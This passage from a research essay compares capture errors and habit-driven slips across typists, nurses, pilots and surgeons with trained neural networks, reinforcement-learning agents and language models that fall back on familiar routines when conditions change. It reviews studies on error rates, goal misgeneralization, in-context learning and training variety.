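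Brodbeck and colleagues also found that some classes of error took longer to handle than others. Experts may therefore have saved time by making a different mix of errors, as well as by being better at fixing them. If a knowledge error takes anyone 5 minutes to handle and a slip takes 30 seconds, a novice with 4 knowledge errors and 6 slips would lose 23 minutes, while an expert with 1 knowledge error and 9 slips would lose 9.5 minutes.

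### Professional typists and beginners

Typing allows a cleaner comparison, because each keystroke is an opportunity for error and researchers can count every keystroke. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, compared six professional typists with high-school students in a beginners' class. The professionals were told to type for speed and not to worry about errors. They copied magazine articles at 61 to 90 words a minute, with error rates from 0.4% to 1.9%. The students typed about 20 words a minute, with an error rate of 3.2%.

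Multiplying each error rate by each type's share of errors shows which errors the professionals had got rid of. The professionals' figures are averages over the six typists.

| Type of error | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a wrong key | 2.4% | 0.17% |
| Inserting an extra letter | 0.29% | 0.46% |
| Leaving a letter out | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Swapping two letters | 0.13% | 0.06% |
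| All errors, including other types | 3.2% | 0.95% |

Professional typists struck a wrong key about a fourteenth as often as students did, but they inserted extra letters at least as often. One professional made over half of the group's insertions, and without that typist the group's insertion rate is 0.27%, almost the same as the students'. Insertions made up about a tenth of the students' errors and about half of the professionals', mainly because the professionals made fewer errors of other kinds. In most of the insertions that Grudin examined on video, one finger hit two keys, which is a slip but not a capture error.

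Habit did contribute to wrong-key errors. When typists confused two neighbouring keys, they more often replaced the rarer letter with the more common one than the reverse, even after a correction for letter frequency. This held for 31 of 38 key pairs among the students and 18 of 24 among the professionals. The preference for the common letter was therefore no stronger in the professionals, and because they confused keys much less often, it caused them far fewer errors. The students had been typing for only a few weeks, so the preference must either form quickly or come from somewhere else, such as years of reading and writing.

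The professionals also made errors that look more like Norman's missed turn. One typed "nevery gulp" instead of "never gulp" shortly after typing "everything". Both "never" and "everything" contain "ever", so the branch point comes after the "r". Grudin connects such errors with Norman's account of slips. He gives examples rather than a rate, so we can't tell whether professionals are more prone to these errors than students at the same branch points.

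The typing data also show why it matters whether errors are counted per minute or per keystroke. If the error rates are per character, the professionals made about 3.7 errors a minute and the students 3.2. Someone who counted each group's errors for an hour would conclude that skill made no difference or did slight harm, even though it cut the risk of error on each keystroke by about 70%. Office workers who know their programs well probably also do more in an hour than novices, so the finding that they make no fewer errors is compatible with a lower rate of slips per action.

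### Nurses giving drugs

Nurses giving drugs on a hospital ward follow practised steps but are often interrupted, and an error can do serious harm. In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals as they gave 4,271 drugs to 720 patients. An observer shadowed each nurse and recorded procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity properly. The researchers then compared these observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

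| Share of drug administrations | No interruptions | Three interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one procedural failure | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| At least one clinical error | 25.3% | 38.9% |

In the researchers' statistical analysis, each interruption raised procedural failures by 12.1% and clinical errors by 12.7%. But only about 175 administrations had exactly three interruptions. The published totals imply that the other 2,091 interrupted administrations had a clinical error rate of 23.5%, slightly lower than without interruptions, and a procedural failure rate of 78.1%, higher than without interruptions. The raw figures therefore show a steadier rise in procedural failures than in clinical errors.

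Task difficulty may also explain part of the link. A drug that takes ten minutes to prepare leaves more time for interruptions than one that takes two, and there are probably more ways to get it wrong. Interruptions and errors would then occur together even if interruptions caused no errors.

Thomas, Donohue-Porter and Fishbein (2017), in *Impact of Interruptions, Distractions, and Cognitive Load on Procedure Failures*, found no significant link between interruptions and either procedural failures or medication errors. They studied 79 nurses in nine hospitals over 857 episodes, each covering all the drugs a nurse gave one patient on one occasion. Procedural failures occurred in 81.3% of episodes and medication errors in 8.3%. The researchers had chosen their sample size expecting errors in about 20% of episodes, so they may have missed a real effect on medication errors.

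In the 2010 results, more experienced nurses were no less likely to make a clinical error, and they had higher rates of procedural failure. These failures included not checking a patient's identification correctly before giving a drug, according to the researchers' summary in Safety and Health Informatics in Practice Series (2011).

In the laboratory, practice made people more likely to lose their place after an interruption. If the same thing happens on hospital wards, interruptions should cause more errors in experienced nurses' work than in beginners'. The 2010 analysis does not appear to have tested this. It describes the link between interruptions and clinical errors as independent of nurse characteristics. That probably means differences between nurses did not explain the link, but interruptions could still affect experienced nurses more.

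In the 2017 study, older nurses had a higher risk of medication error. The study excluded nurses with less than six months on their unit, and participants averaged almost ten years' experience, so it could not compare experienced nurses with real beginners. Age is also a poor measure of practice, since some people enter nursing late. The result was only just significant after adjusting for the number of drugs given, and Thomas and colleagues call for more research before anyone draws conclusions from it.

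### Slips or shortcuts?

An observer can see that a nurse didn't check a patient's wristband, but not whether she forgot or chose to skip the check. Reason calls a deliberate departure from safe procedure a violation. Unlike forgetting, which is a lapse, a violation doesn't involve losing control of a routine. A nurse who has looked after the same patient for a week may think the check is pointless, and an experienced nurse may be more confident about skipping it.

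The sheer number of failures suggests that many were deliberate. The 2010 study counted ten kinds of procedural failure. If all ten were possible every time and were independent of each other, a 69.6% chance of at least one failure would mean that nurses failed at about 11% of the steps. Even in the UNRAVEL task, people made sequence errors on only about 2% of the steps in uninterrupted work. Trained nurses would have to be remarkably forgetful to reach 11% through lapses alone. (The steps were surely not all equally prone to failure. But if nurses nearly always skipped a few of them and rarely skipped the rest, that would also point to choice or custom.)

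Differences between hospitals also suggest that local custom may contribute to procedural failures. In the 2017 study, the share of episodes with a procedural failure ranged from 36.5% in one hospital to 97.7% in another, and memory is unlikely to differ that much between hospitals. Some of the gap may come from the observers, since each hospital supplied its own, although the researchers had trained them and checked that they agreed.

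Interruptions could have caused lapses or deliberate omissions. A nurse who returns from a phone call may forget that she hasn't checked the wristband, or may be running late and decide to skip the check. The rise from 69.6% to 84.6% is therefore an upper estimate of the lapses that three interruptions added, and only if the two sets of administrations didn't differ in any other way.

A deliberate shortcut can turn into a lapse. Suppose a nurse decides to skip the identity check for patients she knows. After a few hundred repetitions, she skips it without deciding to, because the routine she has practised doesn't include it. One day she has a new patient and intends to check, but follows the shortened routine as usual. This is a capture error, and her earlier shortcuts created the habit that caused it. Experience would then increase procedural failures in two ways, by making people more willing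 to skip steps and by making the skipping habitual. Her capture rate would be the proportion of occasions on which she meant to check but didn't, and no observer recorded those intentions.

Researchers could separate forgotten checks from deliberately skipped ones by prompting some nurses at the moment of the check. A prompt should help a nurse who meant to check and forgot, but it should have little effect on one who considers the check a waste of time. If prompts removed the difference between experienced and inexperienced nurses, the difference probably came from lapses and captures.

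### Intravenous drugs

In a later study, *Errors in the administration of intravenous medications in hospital* (Westbrook, Rob and colleagues, 2011), some of the same researchers observed 107 nurses preparing and giving 568 intravenous drugs on six wards in two hospitals. Nurses with more clinical experience made fewer and less severe errors. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of the errors suggested gaps in skill and knowledge. They link others to routine violations, which nurses had probably learned at work.

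The two results are compatible if experience reduces some kinds of error more than others. A nurse giving an intravenous drug may have to mix it, calculate a volume and control how fast it enters the vein, and could get any of these wrong through lack of knowledge. Giving a tablet requires less knowledge, so a greater share of the errors should come from inattention or custom. Experience would then help most with intravenous drugs, just as it reduced the office workers' knowledge errors but not their total errors.

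Violations may be an exception to the benefits of experience because people learn them on the job. A new nurse who watches her colleagues give an injection faster than the guidelines recommend may pick up their timing. With more time on that ward, she would become more skilful at giving injections but would also give them too fast more consistently.

Nurses in the intravenous study knew that the researchers were looking for errors, so its results may underestimate the true rates, according to another issue of Safety and Health Informatics in Practice Series. Observation could also distort the comparison by experience, because people can choose to stop taking shortcuts while someone watches, which they can't do with lapses. If experienced nurses normally take more shortcuts than beginners, observation would make them look better by comparison than they usually are.

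Studies at other hospitals have had mixed results. *Medication administration errors and contributing factors among nurses*, a survey of tertiary hospitals in Addis Ababa, found that a lack of work experience was associated with more medication errors, as were interruptions and the absence of a guideline. But when Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2024) observed nurses on children's wards, no characteristic of the nurses predicted errors, according to IVTeam's *Medication administration errors in children*. Intravenous drugs carried a higher risk on those wards too, so the difference between intravenous and other drugs does not by itself explain when experience helps.

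None of these studies followed the same nurses over time. Nurses with twenty years' experience trained under older procedures, and some of their former colleagues have left the job or moved into management. If careful nurses are promoted to management, the most experienced nurses still giving drugs could have a high error rate even though practice made nobody less careful. If nurses who make serious errors leave instead, experience would look more protective than it is.

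### What airline crews report

Incident reports include errors that observers would rarely see, but they don't record how often people did the same thing correctly. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration set up in 1975, collects voluntary incident reports from pilots and others. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) used these reports to study errors on commercial passenger flights. Of the 1,091 reports that met the initial criteria, 245 described a crew error in enough detail to analyse.

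She classified 20% of the errors as slips, 41% as lapses and 39% as mistakes. Separately, she classified 76% as skill-based, 14% as rule-based and 10% as knowledge-based. Under the definitions used here, the 76% figure overstates how many of these highly trained people's errors were failures of execution. The skill-based group contains 185 errors, but slips and lapses together come to 150, so the group must include at least 35 errors she had classified as mistakes. Because this report treats all mistakes as rule-based or knowledge-based, the share of skill-based errors is about 61%, and most of those are lapses.

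Alexander describes a clear example of a capture error, in which a pilot used to flying with a flight engineer turned around to speak to one, or to hand over a task, in an aircraft that had none. She reports 49 slips in total but does not say how many were captures, so the number of captures is at most 49.

Slips and lapses, the two kinds of execution error, also differed in what caused the inattention. Interruptions, for instance by a flight attendant, contributed to 20 lapses and no slips, while equipment trouble and time pressure contributed to both. This fits the idea that interruptions mainly make people forget a step or lose their place, rather than carry out the wrong routine.

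The reports leave out most of the errors that pilots catch quickly. Nobody has a reason to file a report when a pilot sets the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later, and Alexander thinks this is why she found so few slips. Air traffic controllers noticed more than half of the errors in her sample. Suppose (with invented numbers) that pilots make 1,000 slips and catch 95% of them early, but make 100 mistakes and catch only 40% early. That would leave 50 slips and 60 mistakes to report, although pilots made ten times as many slips.

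The mix was different in an analysis of aviation accidents by Wiegmann and Shappell, which Alexander cites. Mistakes were the most common type, at about 57% of errors. Neither set of records shows the mix of errors that pilots make in the cockpit, because an error has to escape detection several times before it becomes an incident, and more times before it becomes an accident.

Pilots also have an incentive to report deviations that a controller has already seen, because filing a report within ten days can protect them from a penalty for unintentionally breaking a regulation. The same rule may encourage them to describe deliberate shortcuts as accidents. Alexander excluded deliberate violations, but she could only exclude those that pilots had described as deliberate.

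### Why most errors can come from experienced people

Alexander also found that the pilot who was not flying committed 13% of the errors on conventional aircraft and 26% on highly automated aircraft. Automation had given that pilot more to do, such as setting the target altitude, and so more opportunities for error. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that pilots in that role had become more careless.

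Experience creates the same problem on a larger scale, because experienced people do most of the work in many occupations. Imagine that 75% of the malpractice claims in some collection involve experienced surgeons. This sounds like evidence that experience is dangerous, but it can mean almost anything until we know who performed the operations. If experienced surgeons performed a fraction *e* of all operations and account for a fraction *s* of the errors, then

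experienced surgeons' error rate ÷ other surgeons' error rate = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *e*) / *e*]

With *s* at 75%, the result depends entirely on *e*:

| Share of operations by experienced surgeons | Their error rate compared with other surgeons' |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times as high |
| 60% | 2 times as high |
| 75% | the same |
| 90% | one third as high |

In the last case, experienced surgeons might perform 9,000 of 10,000 operations and make 9 errors, while less experienced surgeons perform the other 1,000 and make 3. The experienced surgeons would make three-quarters of the errors, even though their error rate would be one-third that of the others.

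The same calculation applies to routine operations. If 80% of surgical errors happen during routine operations, but 90% of all operations are routine, the error rate in routine operations is only 44% of the rate in unusual ones. The 80% figure is therefore no reason to suspect that surgeons stop paying attention when the work is familiar.

Error rates per operation can still mislead if experienced surgeons get more of the difficult cases. Suppose experienced surgeons make 1 error per 1,000 routine operations and 10 per 1,000 difficult ones, while junior surgeons make 3 and 30. If half of the experienced surgeons' operations are difficult, they average 5.5 errors per 1,000. If only 5% of the juniors' operations are difficult, they average 4.35. The experienced surgeons look worse overall, although they make a third as many errors per operation on both routine and difficult cases. Nursing has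 the same problem if senior nurses look after the sickest patients, who may need more drugs and more complicated ones.

Even a fair comparison of error rates would not give a capture rate, because most operations and drug rounds contain no point at which the familiar routine is wrong. A change of equipment or procedure creates such points on a known date. When a hospital replaces its infusion pumps, for example, it could record each use of the new pump, how long the nurse had used the old one, and whether the nurse began the old sequence of steps. The capture rate at each level of experience would be the share of uses in which nurses began the old sequence, counting only uses where the two sequences differ. If the hospital also recorded how quickly nurses had to act, it could test whether long practice with the old pump causes capture errors mainly in emergencies, as the timing model predicts.

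## Simulations and reinforcement-learning agents trained for different lengths of time

A hospital can rarely record every use of a new pump, but researchers can run an equivalent test on an AI system whenever they like. They can save copies of the system at several stages of training, called checkpoints, put each copy in the same altered setting, and count how often it follows the old routine. Unlike with nurses, they can also train two systems for the same length of time on different mixes of tasks.

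These systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which maps situations to actions.

### Two kinds of commitment

An agent can be committed to a routine in two senses. With its weights fixed, it may run the routine where the routine is wrong, which is the closer match to a capture error. Or it may be slow to learn something better once training resumes in the new setting, which is more like the trouble Hardwick's 20-day group had in learning the swapped keys.

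An agent can keep following the old routine just after a change without being slow to learn the new task, or the reverse. Longer training could make it follow the old routine more often at first but master the new task in fewer updates, similar to the pattern in the overtrained rats.

Frequency imbalance and response strength have clear counterparts in networks and carry over more easily than some other human mechanisms. If one action earned the reward in most training situations, training makes that action more likely in many of them, and the weights store this tendency.

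An equivalent of withdrawn attention is harder to find in neural networks. Norman's driver misses his turn because he is thinking about something else, but an ordinary network processes its whole input at every step, however long it has been trained. (Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have a component called attention, but it only calculates how much each part of the input should influence the others.) A network can learn to ignore part of its input, but it then ignores that part every time rather than occasionally.

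The timing model, in which the familiar action is ready sooner, doesn't carry over easily to trained agents. A standard network does the same amount of computation for familiar and unfamiliar actions, so the familiar one has no head start. A simple policy also has no intention separate from its behaviour, so we can't ask what the agent meant to do. The closest equivalent to a capture error is when the agent takes the familiar action even though its input contains enough information to identify the right one.

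### A network that put cream in tea

In 2004 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a small network to make instant coffee and tea. At each step, the input described the object the network was looking at and the object it was holding, and the output was an action such as "pick up" or "pour". Fifty hidden units, whose activity fed back into the network at the next step, let it keep track of what it had already done. Coffee took 37 steps and tea took 20, and both included the same routine for adding sugar. The end of this routine was a branch point, because the tea was then ready to drink but some versions of the coffee task still needed cream.

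The trained network made no errors until Botvinick and Plaut simulated distraction by adding random noise to its hidden units. With a little noise, it made errors mostly at the transitions between subtasks, where it inserted a whole familiar sequence in the wrong place. Its most common error when making tea was adding cream, which closely resembles Reason's strong habit intrusions.

To test whether frequency mattered, they retrained the network on three mixes of the two tasks. The odds of putting cream in tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. They got similar results when they kept the number of tea examples constant, so the extra slips came from more practice at coffee rather than less practice at tea.

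The network used similar patterns of activity for "finished the sugar, making tea" and "finished the sugar, making coffee". Noise shifted the tea pattern towards the coffee pattern, and if the shift was large enough, the network reached for the cream. When coffee was more common in training, a smaller shift was enough. The simulation implements Norman's claim that a capture error needs both a strong habit and a weak intention.

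But the researchers set the amount of noise themselves. Nothing in the network made it more distractible as it became more skilled, so the model can't show whether practice leads to missed checks. The comparison also varied the mix of tasks rather than the length of training, since all three versions trained until their errors stopped falling.

The model predicted that distracting people in the middle of a subtask would do more harm than distracting them near its end. This was surprising because distraction just before the branch point should do the most harm if only a check at that moment matters. In the network, the patterns for different contexts were most alike in the middle of a subtask, so after a disturbance there, the context was already lost by the time the network reached the branch point. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed the prediction by repeatedly interrupting people as they made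 coffee.

In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) challenged Botvinick and Plaut's claim that schemas and goals play no causal role in routine behaviour and only describe what the network does. They compared the network with their own computer model of contention scheduling, in which schemas and goals are separate parts that control action. They also questioned how much the choice of training examples had shaped the network's errors.

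In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for fundamental problems with the theory. The critics rejected this and complained that Botvinick and Plaut had not considered how their proposed repairs would affect one another.

The dispute matters for predicting the effect of practice. If the system stores goals separately from routines, practice can strengthen a routine without weakening the goal that can override it. If the same weights store both, extra training on making coffee also changes the only weights that keep the network on the task of making tea.

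Some later work supports the critics. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticises the network for learning in an implausible way and failing to account for goal-directed behaviour, and proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy for both. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted their routines quite readily to changed circumstances, and in which their next step did not depend only on how often steps had occurred together. These results would be hard to explain by frequency alone.

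In Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal's *The Goal Circuit Model*, a goal system guides the network from above, and learning appears to reduce the need for its guidance over time. This may be a counterpart to people paying less attention to a task as they practise it. An AI system with both a planner and a faster learned policy, unlike one with only a policy, could become prone to capture errors in the same way if its designers let the planner step in less often as the policy improved.

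### An action preference that ignores context

The coffee network learned by copying correct sequences. An agent that learns from reward can come to prefer a common action for a different reason: favouring it in every context raises the average reward. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Connect the Dots* using a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a context, makes one choice and gets a reward.

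The task has two contexts and two actions. In context 1, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In context 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent can see which context it is in, so it can always earn 0.6. It can also ignore the context and always choose action 1, but how much that earns depends on the mix of contexts in training.

| Share of training in context 1 | Average reward, always action 1 | Average reward, choosing by context |
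|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Guessing earns an average reward of 0.50 with any mix of contexts. When the contexts are equally common, always choosing action 1 is no better than guessing. With an 80:20 mix, it achieves more than half of the possible improvement over guessing. If the mix then reversed to 20:80 and the agent's weights stayed the same, the agent's average reward would fall below that of guessing, to 0.44.

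The policy in the analysis works by adding up evidence. Its log-odds of choosing action 1 (the logarithm of the probability of action 1 divided by the probability of action 2) are

log-odds of action 1 = *w*₁*z*₁ − *w*₂*z*₂ + *b*₁ − *b*₂

The *z* terms describe the context, with values of 0.6 and 0.4 or the reverse. The *w* terms set how strongly the context affects the choice, and the *b* terms are biases that are the same in every context.

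As an invented example, suppose the context contributes −1 to the log-odds of choosing action 1, which is the wrong action. Without a bias, the agent chooses it 27% of the time. A learned bias of +3 brings the total to +2 and raises the error rate to 88%, even though the context evidence is unchanged. If further training strengthened the context evidence to −5 and left the bias alone, the total would be −2 and the error rate would drop to 12%. Whether more training helps therefore depends on which grows faster, the bias or the context evidence.

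Chen and colleagues prove that with a balanced mix, the bias stays at zero while the context's influence keeps growing, so the policy approaches the right choice in both contexts. With an unbalanced mix, the bias grows from the start and can dominate for a long time. Given unlimited training, the policy still learns the right choice in both contexts, because the context weights can grow without limit.

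The eventual recovery can take a very long time. For an 80:20 mix, a rough solution of the equations puts it at billions of times the 800,000 updates in Chen and colleagues' simulation. Recovery is slow because the policy learns from the actions it tries, and once it almost always picks action 1, it gets little evidence that action 2 earns more reward in the rarer context.

The agent may never recover if training includes weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. In the simulation with weight decay, the agent with the 80:20 mix kept its preference for the common action. The two contexts look similar, so the policy needs large weights to tell them apart, but only small weights to favour one action in both. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the weight-decay penalty for being right in both contexts is 125 times the penalty for preferring one action everywhere with equal strength.

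With weight decay, agents trained on a 60:40 mix did almost as well as the balanced agent, whichever context was more common at test. Agents trained on a 70:30 or more uneven mix developed large biases. That threshold depends on the details of this tiny problem, so we shouldn't expect 60:40 to be a safe ratio for other systems.

The main part of the same work trains language-model agents on games. One game randomly reassigns four action labels to four directions in each new environment, so the agent can't develop a preference for any one label and has to learn from experience which direction each one leads.

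### When stored answers replace the context

Longer training can also make a network rely on stored answers, even where it used to read the right answer from its input. Researchers have studied this in transformers trained to label handwritten characters. Each training example shows two characters with their labels, then a third for the network to label, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two.

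The network can solve the task by finding the matching character and copying its label, which is a form of in-context learning. But each kind of character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can also memorise the labels in its weights.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning appeared and then faded as training went on, and the network came to rely on memorised answers instead. Earlier work had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the skill had looked permanent. The network's error on its training task kept falling, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen steady improvement. Similarly, Frölich's participants got better on ordinary trials while the learned sequence led them into error more often.

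Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer trained on 12,800 classes of character. In a test that comes close to measuring a capture rate, they swapped the two labels in the context, so that the context called for one answer and training for the other. Early in training, the network mostly followed the context. Later the two strategies were about evenly matched, and by the end the network gave the label it had learned in training almost every time. The two strategies overlapped from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

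The final network still made some use of the context. It chose the label it had memorised when that label was one of the two shown, regardless of which character the label was paired with. When neither label was the trained one, its accuracy was barely above chance.

Singh and colleagues traced the switch to the first layer. Early on, this layer copied information about each character to the label that followed it, which let the second layer find the label belonging to the matching character. Later the first layer stopped passing this information on, while the second layer worked much as before. This is perhaps the closest thing to withdrawn attention in an ordinary network, since longer training stopped it from using information that was still in its input. Unlike a person whose mind has wandered from the road, the network would need retraining to use that information again.

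The old label was never an error during training, because the labels never changed. The network therefore never encountered a branch point where memory and context disagreed, and was never penalised for relying on memory. It is like a driver who has gone straight home thousands of times and never turned off.

Changing the training data prevented in-context learning from fading. In the original set-up, the character to be labelled was a different drawing from its match in the context. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, in-context learning appeared and then persisted. The fading therefore depended on both long training and data that gave stored answers an advantage in the long run.

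*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model that also supports this. In the model, a gate chooses between a predictor based on the context and one based on the weights. The paper identifies properties of the training data that make in-context learning appear and later disappear. A full transformer trained on similar data behaved much as the model predicted.

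### Specialised policies and sudden changes

An agent can also fail after a change because it has learned the details of one environment too closely. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with an agent that pays a penalty for tailoring its actions to its location. The agent keeps a running record of how often it takes each action overall. Its reward at each step is

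adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability of the action here ÷ overall probability of the action)

If the agent moves right a quarter of the time overall but always does so on one particular square, then with β at 1 the penalty is about 1.4 points for each move right from that square. An ordinary step loses 1 point, so the agent will learn a special response for that square only if the response gains more points than the penalty takes away.

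The agents had to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes or off a cliff. They trained on 20 versions of the grid in turn, with the hazards in different places in each, and made 100 attempts at each version. Agents with little or no penalty lost more reward just after a switch than heavily penalised agents, but they ended up with more reward on each version.

This seems to contradict the bandit analysis, in which the agent that favoured one action everywhere failed when conditions changed, but the agents in the two studies had different information. The bandit agent received the context as input, but its general preference overrode it. Wu and Sims's agents received only their current square, so they could not detect that the holes had moved. What they had learned about particular squares became false, and a policy that relied less on it had less to unlearn. In people, acting on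 such outdated knowledge would be closer to a mistake than to a capture error.

A specialised agent's performance can also drop more than a simpler agent's and still be better, as with the bridge experts playing under altered rules. Wu and Sims measured the drop over the first 20 attempts, when the agents were already relearning, so the figure combines the effects of running the old routine and of slow retraining. They also varied the penalty, not the length of training, so their experiment didn't test whether longer training makes policies more specialised, though it may well do so.

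How an agent adapts also depends on whether the old routine stops working. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested agents in small grid worlds whose rules changed without any visible sign. In one, the key that opened a door switched from yellow to blue. In another, deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut.

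Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world, adapted to the change of keys faster than the two agents Balloch compared it with, but it never found the shortcut across the lava. When the yellow key fails, the agent gets no reward and has to try something else. But the long way round the lava still leads to the goal, and an agent that has learned to avoid lava never steps on it, so it never discovers that the lava is safe. In a separate comparison of methods that encourage exploration, agents found the shortcut with some methods but not with others.

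Taking the long way round is comparable to playing the smothered mate in chess. A single test of commitment to a routine can also mislead, because the same agent looked the most flexible in one test and the least flexible in another.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Too much early training on too little experience can make an agent slow to learn anything afterwards. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) had an agent collect about 100 steps of experience, then updated its weights 100,000 times on those steps before normal training began. The agent never recovered, but a newly initialised network could learn from the experience the agent later collected, so the problem was the agent's network rather than its data. They also found that periodically resetting a network's last layers while keeping the stored experience improved learning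 on a range of tasks.

This experiment increased the amount of training to an extreme level without adding any variety. A large number of updates would presumably have done much less harm if the agent had spread them over more experience.

More varied training doesn't always preserve a network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring them to distinguish two new kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler linear model. The training images were highly varied, but the networks were trained on only one pair of classes at a time. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals kept the networks able to learn.

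Plasticity here means the ability to learn from new data, and losing it is different from repeating an old routine. Hardwick's 20-day group learned the swap slowly because people kept pressing the old keys. Dohare's networks had become worse at learning, and they weren't repeating an old answer, because each new pair of classes required new ones. An agent could lose plasticity and still respond well to the context in situations it already knows.

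Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found damage after much shorter training. They trained one network on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, and another on the whole set from the beginning. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the network that started with half the images was worse at classifying new ones. It had more training in total, so the extra training on half the images had done harm that later training on the whole set didn't undo.

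### When longer training or a few exceptions help

Longer training can also move a network away from stored answers. Power and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Grokking*, a study of small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. In one case, a network trained on half of the entries in a table for division with remainders and had to fill in the rest. Within 1,000 updates, it got nearly all of the training entries right but did poorly on the others. It got those right too after close to a million updates.

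Someone who had tested only the early checkpoints would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Longer training had the opposite effect in the character-labelling experiments, where it replaced a general skill with stored answers.

Weight decay may help explain both grokking and the persistent preference in the bandit. Power and colleagues found that it made networks generalise much sooner. A common explanation is that a rule for division can produce every answer with smaller weights than a long list of memorised entries needs, so weight decay favours the rule. In the bandit, the better policy needs larger weights than the crude preference does, so weight decay favours the preference. Training for longer then gives weight decay more time to select the solution with smaller weights, whether or not it is the better one.

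Variety in training has more consistent effects. The best-known examples come from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of levels increased, but some of it remained even at 16,000. Since every agent trained for the same number of steps, this difference was due to variety.

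In those levels the coin is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved it after training and found that agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They were still good at jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies, so they had kept their skills and applied them to the wrong end. With its weights fixed and the coin in plain view, an agent that runs past it is one of the nearest matches to a capture error among trained agents. (It may still be closer to a mistake, if "run to the right" is the only goal the agent ever learned.)

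Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in even a few per cent of the levels made the agents miss the coin much less often.

A few per cent seems very little compared with the bandit, where 20% of training in the rarer context wasn't enough. Three differences between the tasks probably contribute to this. A coin is easy to recognise, whereas the bandit's two contexts look much alike. An agent running through a level will also sometimes touch a misplaced coin by accident, and so learn that the reward comes from coins. And missing the coin in CoinRun earns nothing, while the wrong action in the bandit still earns two-thirds as much as the right one. An agent should therefore learn more from exceptions if it can recognise them, sometimes finds the right response by accident, and loses a lot of reward by missing it.

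### Amount or variety

The evidence suggests that the variety of an agent's training is the main influence on whether it runs an old routine in a new setting. CoinRun agents given the same amount of practice did better on new levels when they had trained on more levels. Botvinick and Plaut's network put cream in tea more often when most of its training was on making coffee. Singh and colleagues kept a transformer using the information in its context by changing its training data, without shortening its training.

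The amount of training also matters, but its effect differed between experiments. Longer training made networks switch from using the context to using stored answers in one kind of task, and from stored answers to a general rule in another. It seems to move a network closer to whatever solution its data and training method favour. If the training never includes a case where the routine is wrong, nothing prevents the routine from becoming dominant, and longer training gives it more time to do so. But the agent can use that extra time to learn the exceptions if they are common and easy to recognise.

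Slow retraining follows a different pattern, because both heavy early training on little data and a long succession of varied tasks damaged later learning. More variety may therefore make an agent less likely to run the wrong routine, but it may not keep the agent able to learn a new one.

The best evidence about training length comes from small networks that label characters or do arithmetic, not from agents that act over many steps. Researchers could test its effect on agents directly in CoinRun by training some with the coin always at the right and others with it moved in 5% of levels, saving a checkpoint every few million steps, and recording how often each checkpoint runs past a misplaced coin. If variety determines whether agents become more or less prone to this error, and longer training only strengthens that tendency, the difference between the two groups' error rates should grow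 as training continues. If practice itself makes agents rigid, both groups should start missing more coins, including the one that had seen exceptions from the beginning.

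## Language models that fall back on familiar solutions

Large language models learn from text that contains many famous puzzles and their answers. A common way to test whether a model can leave a familiar solution is to change one condition in such a puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, then see whether the model still gives that answer. The changed condition acts as a branch point, because the rest of the puzzle still points to the old solution.

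Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. Some models, called reasoning models, also learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

### Reasoning models that override the question

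Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built 164 altered problems for *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. For the mathematical ones, they started with 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school contest, and 130 of the hardest problems from MATH500, a standard test set. One language model proposed five altered versions of each problem. A second model rejected versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest. Only 84 of the 1,100 versions passed both checks. The other 80 problems were altered versions of classic logic puzzles.

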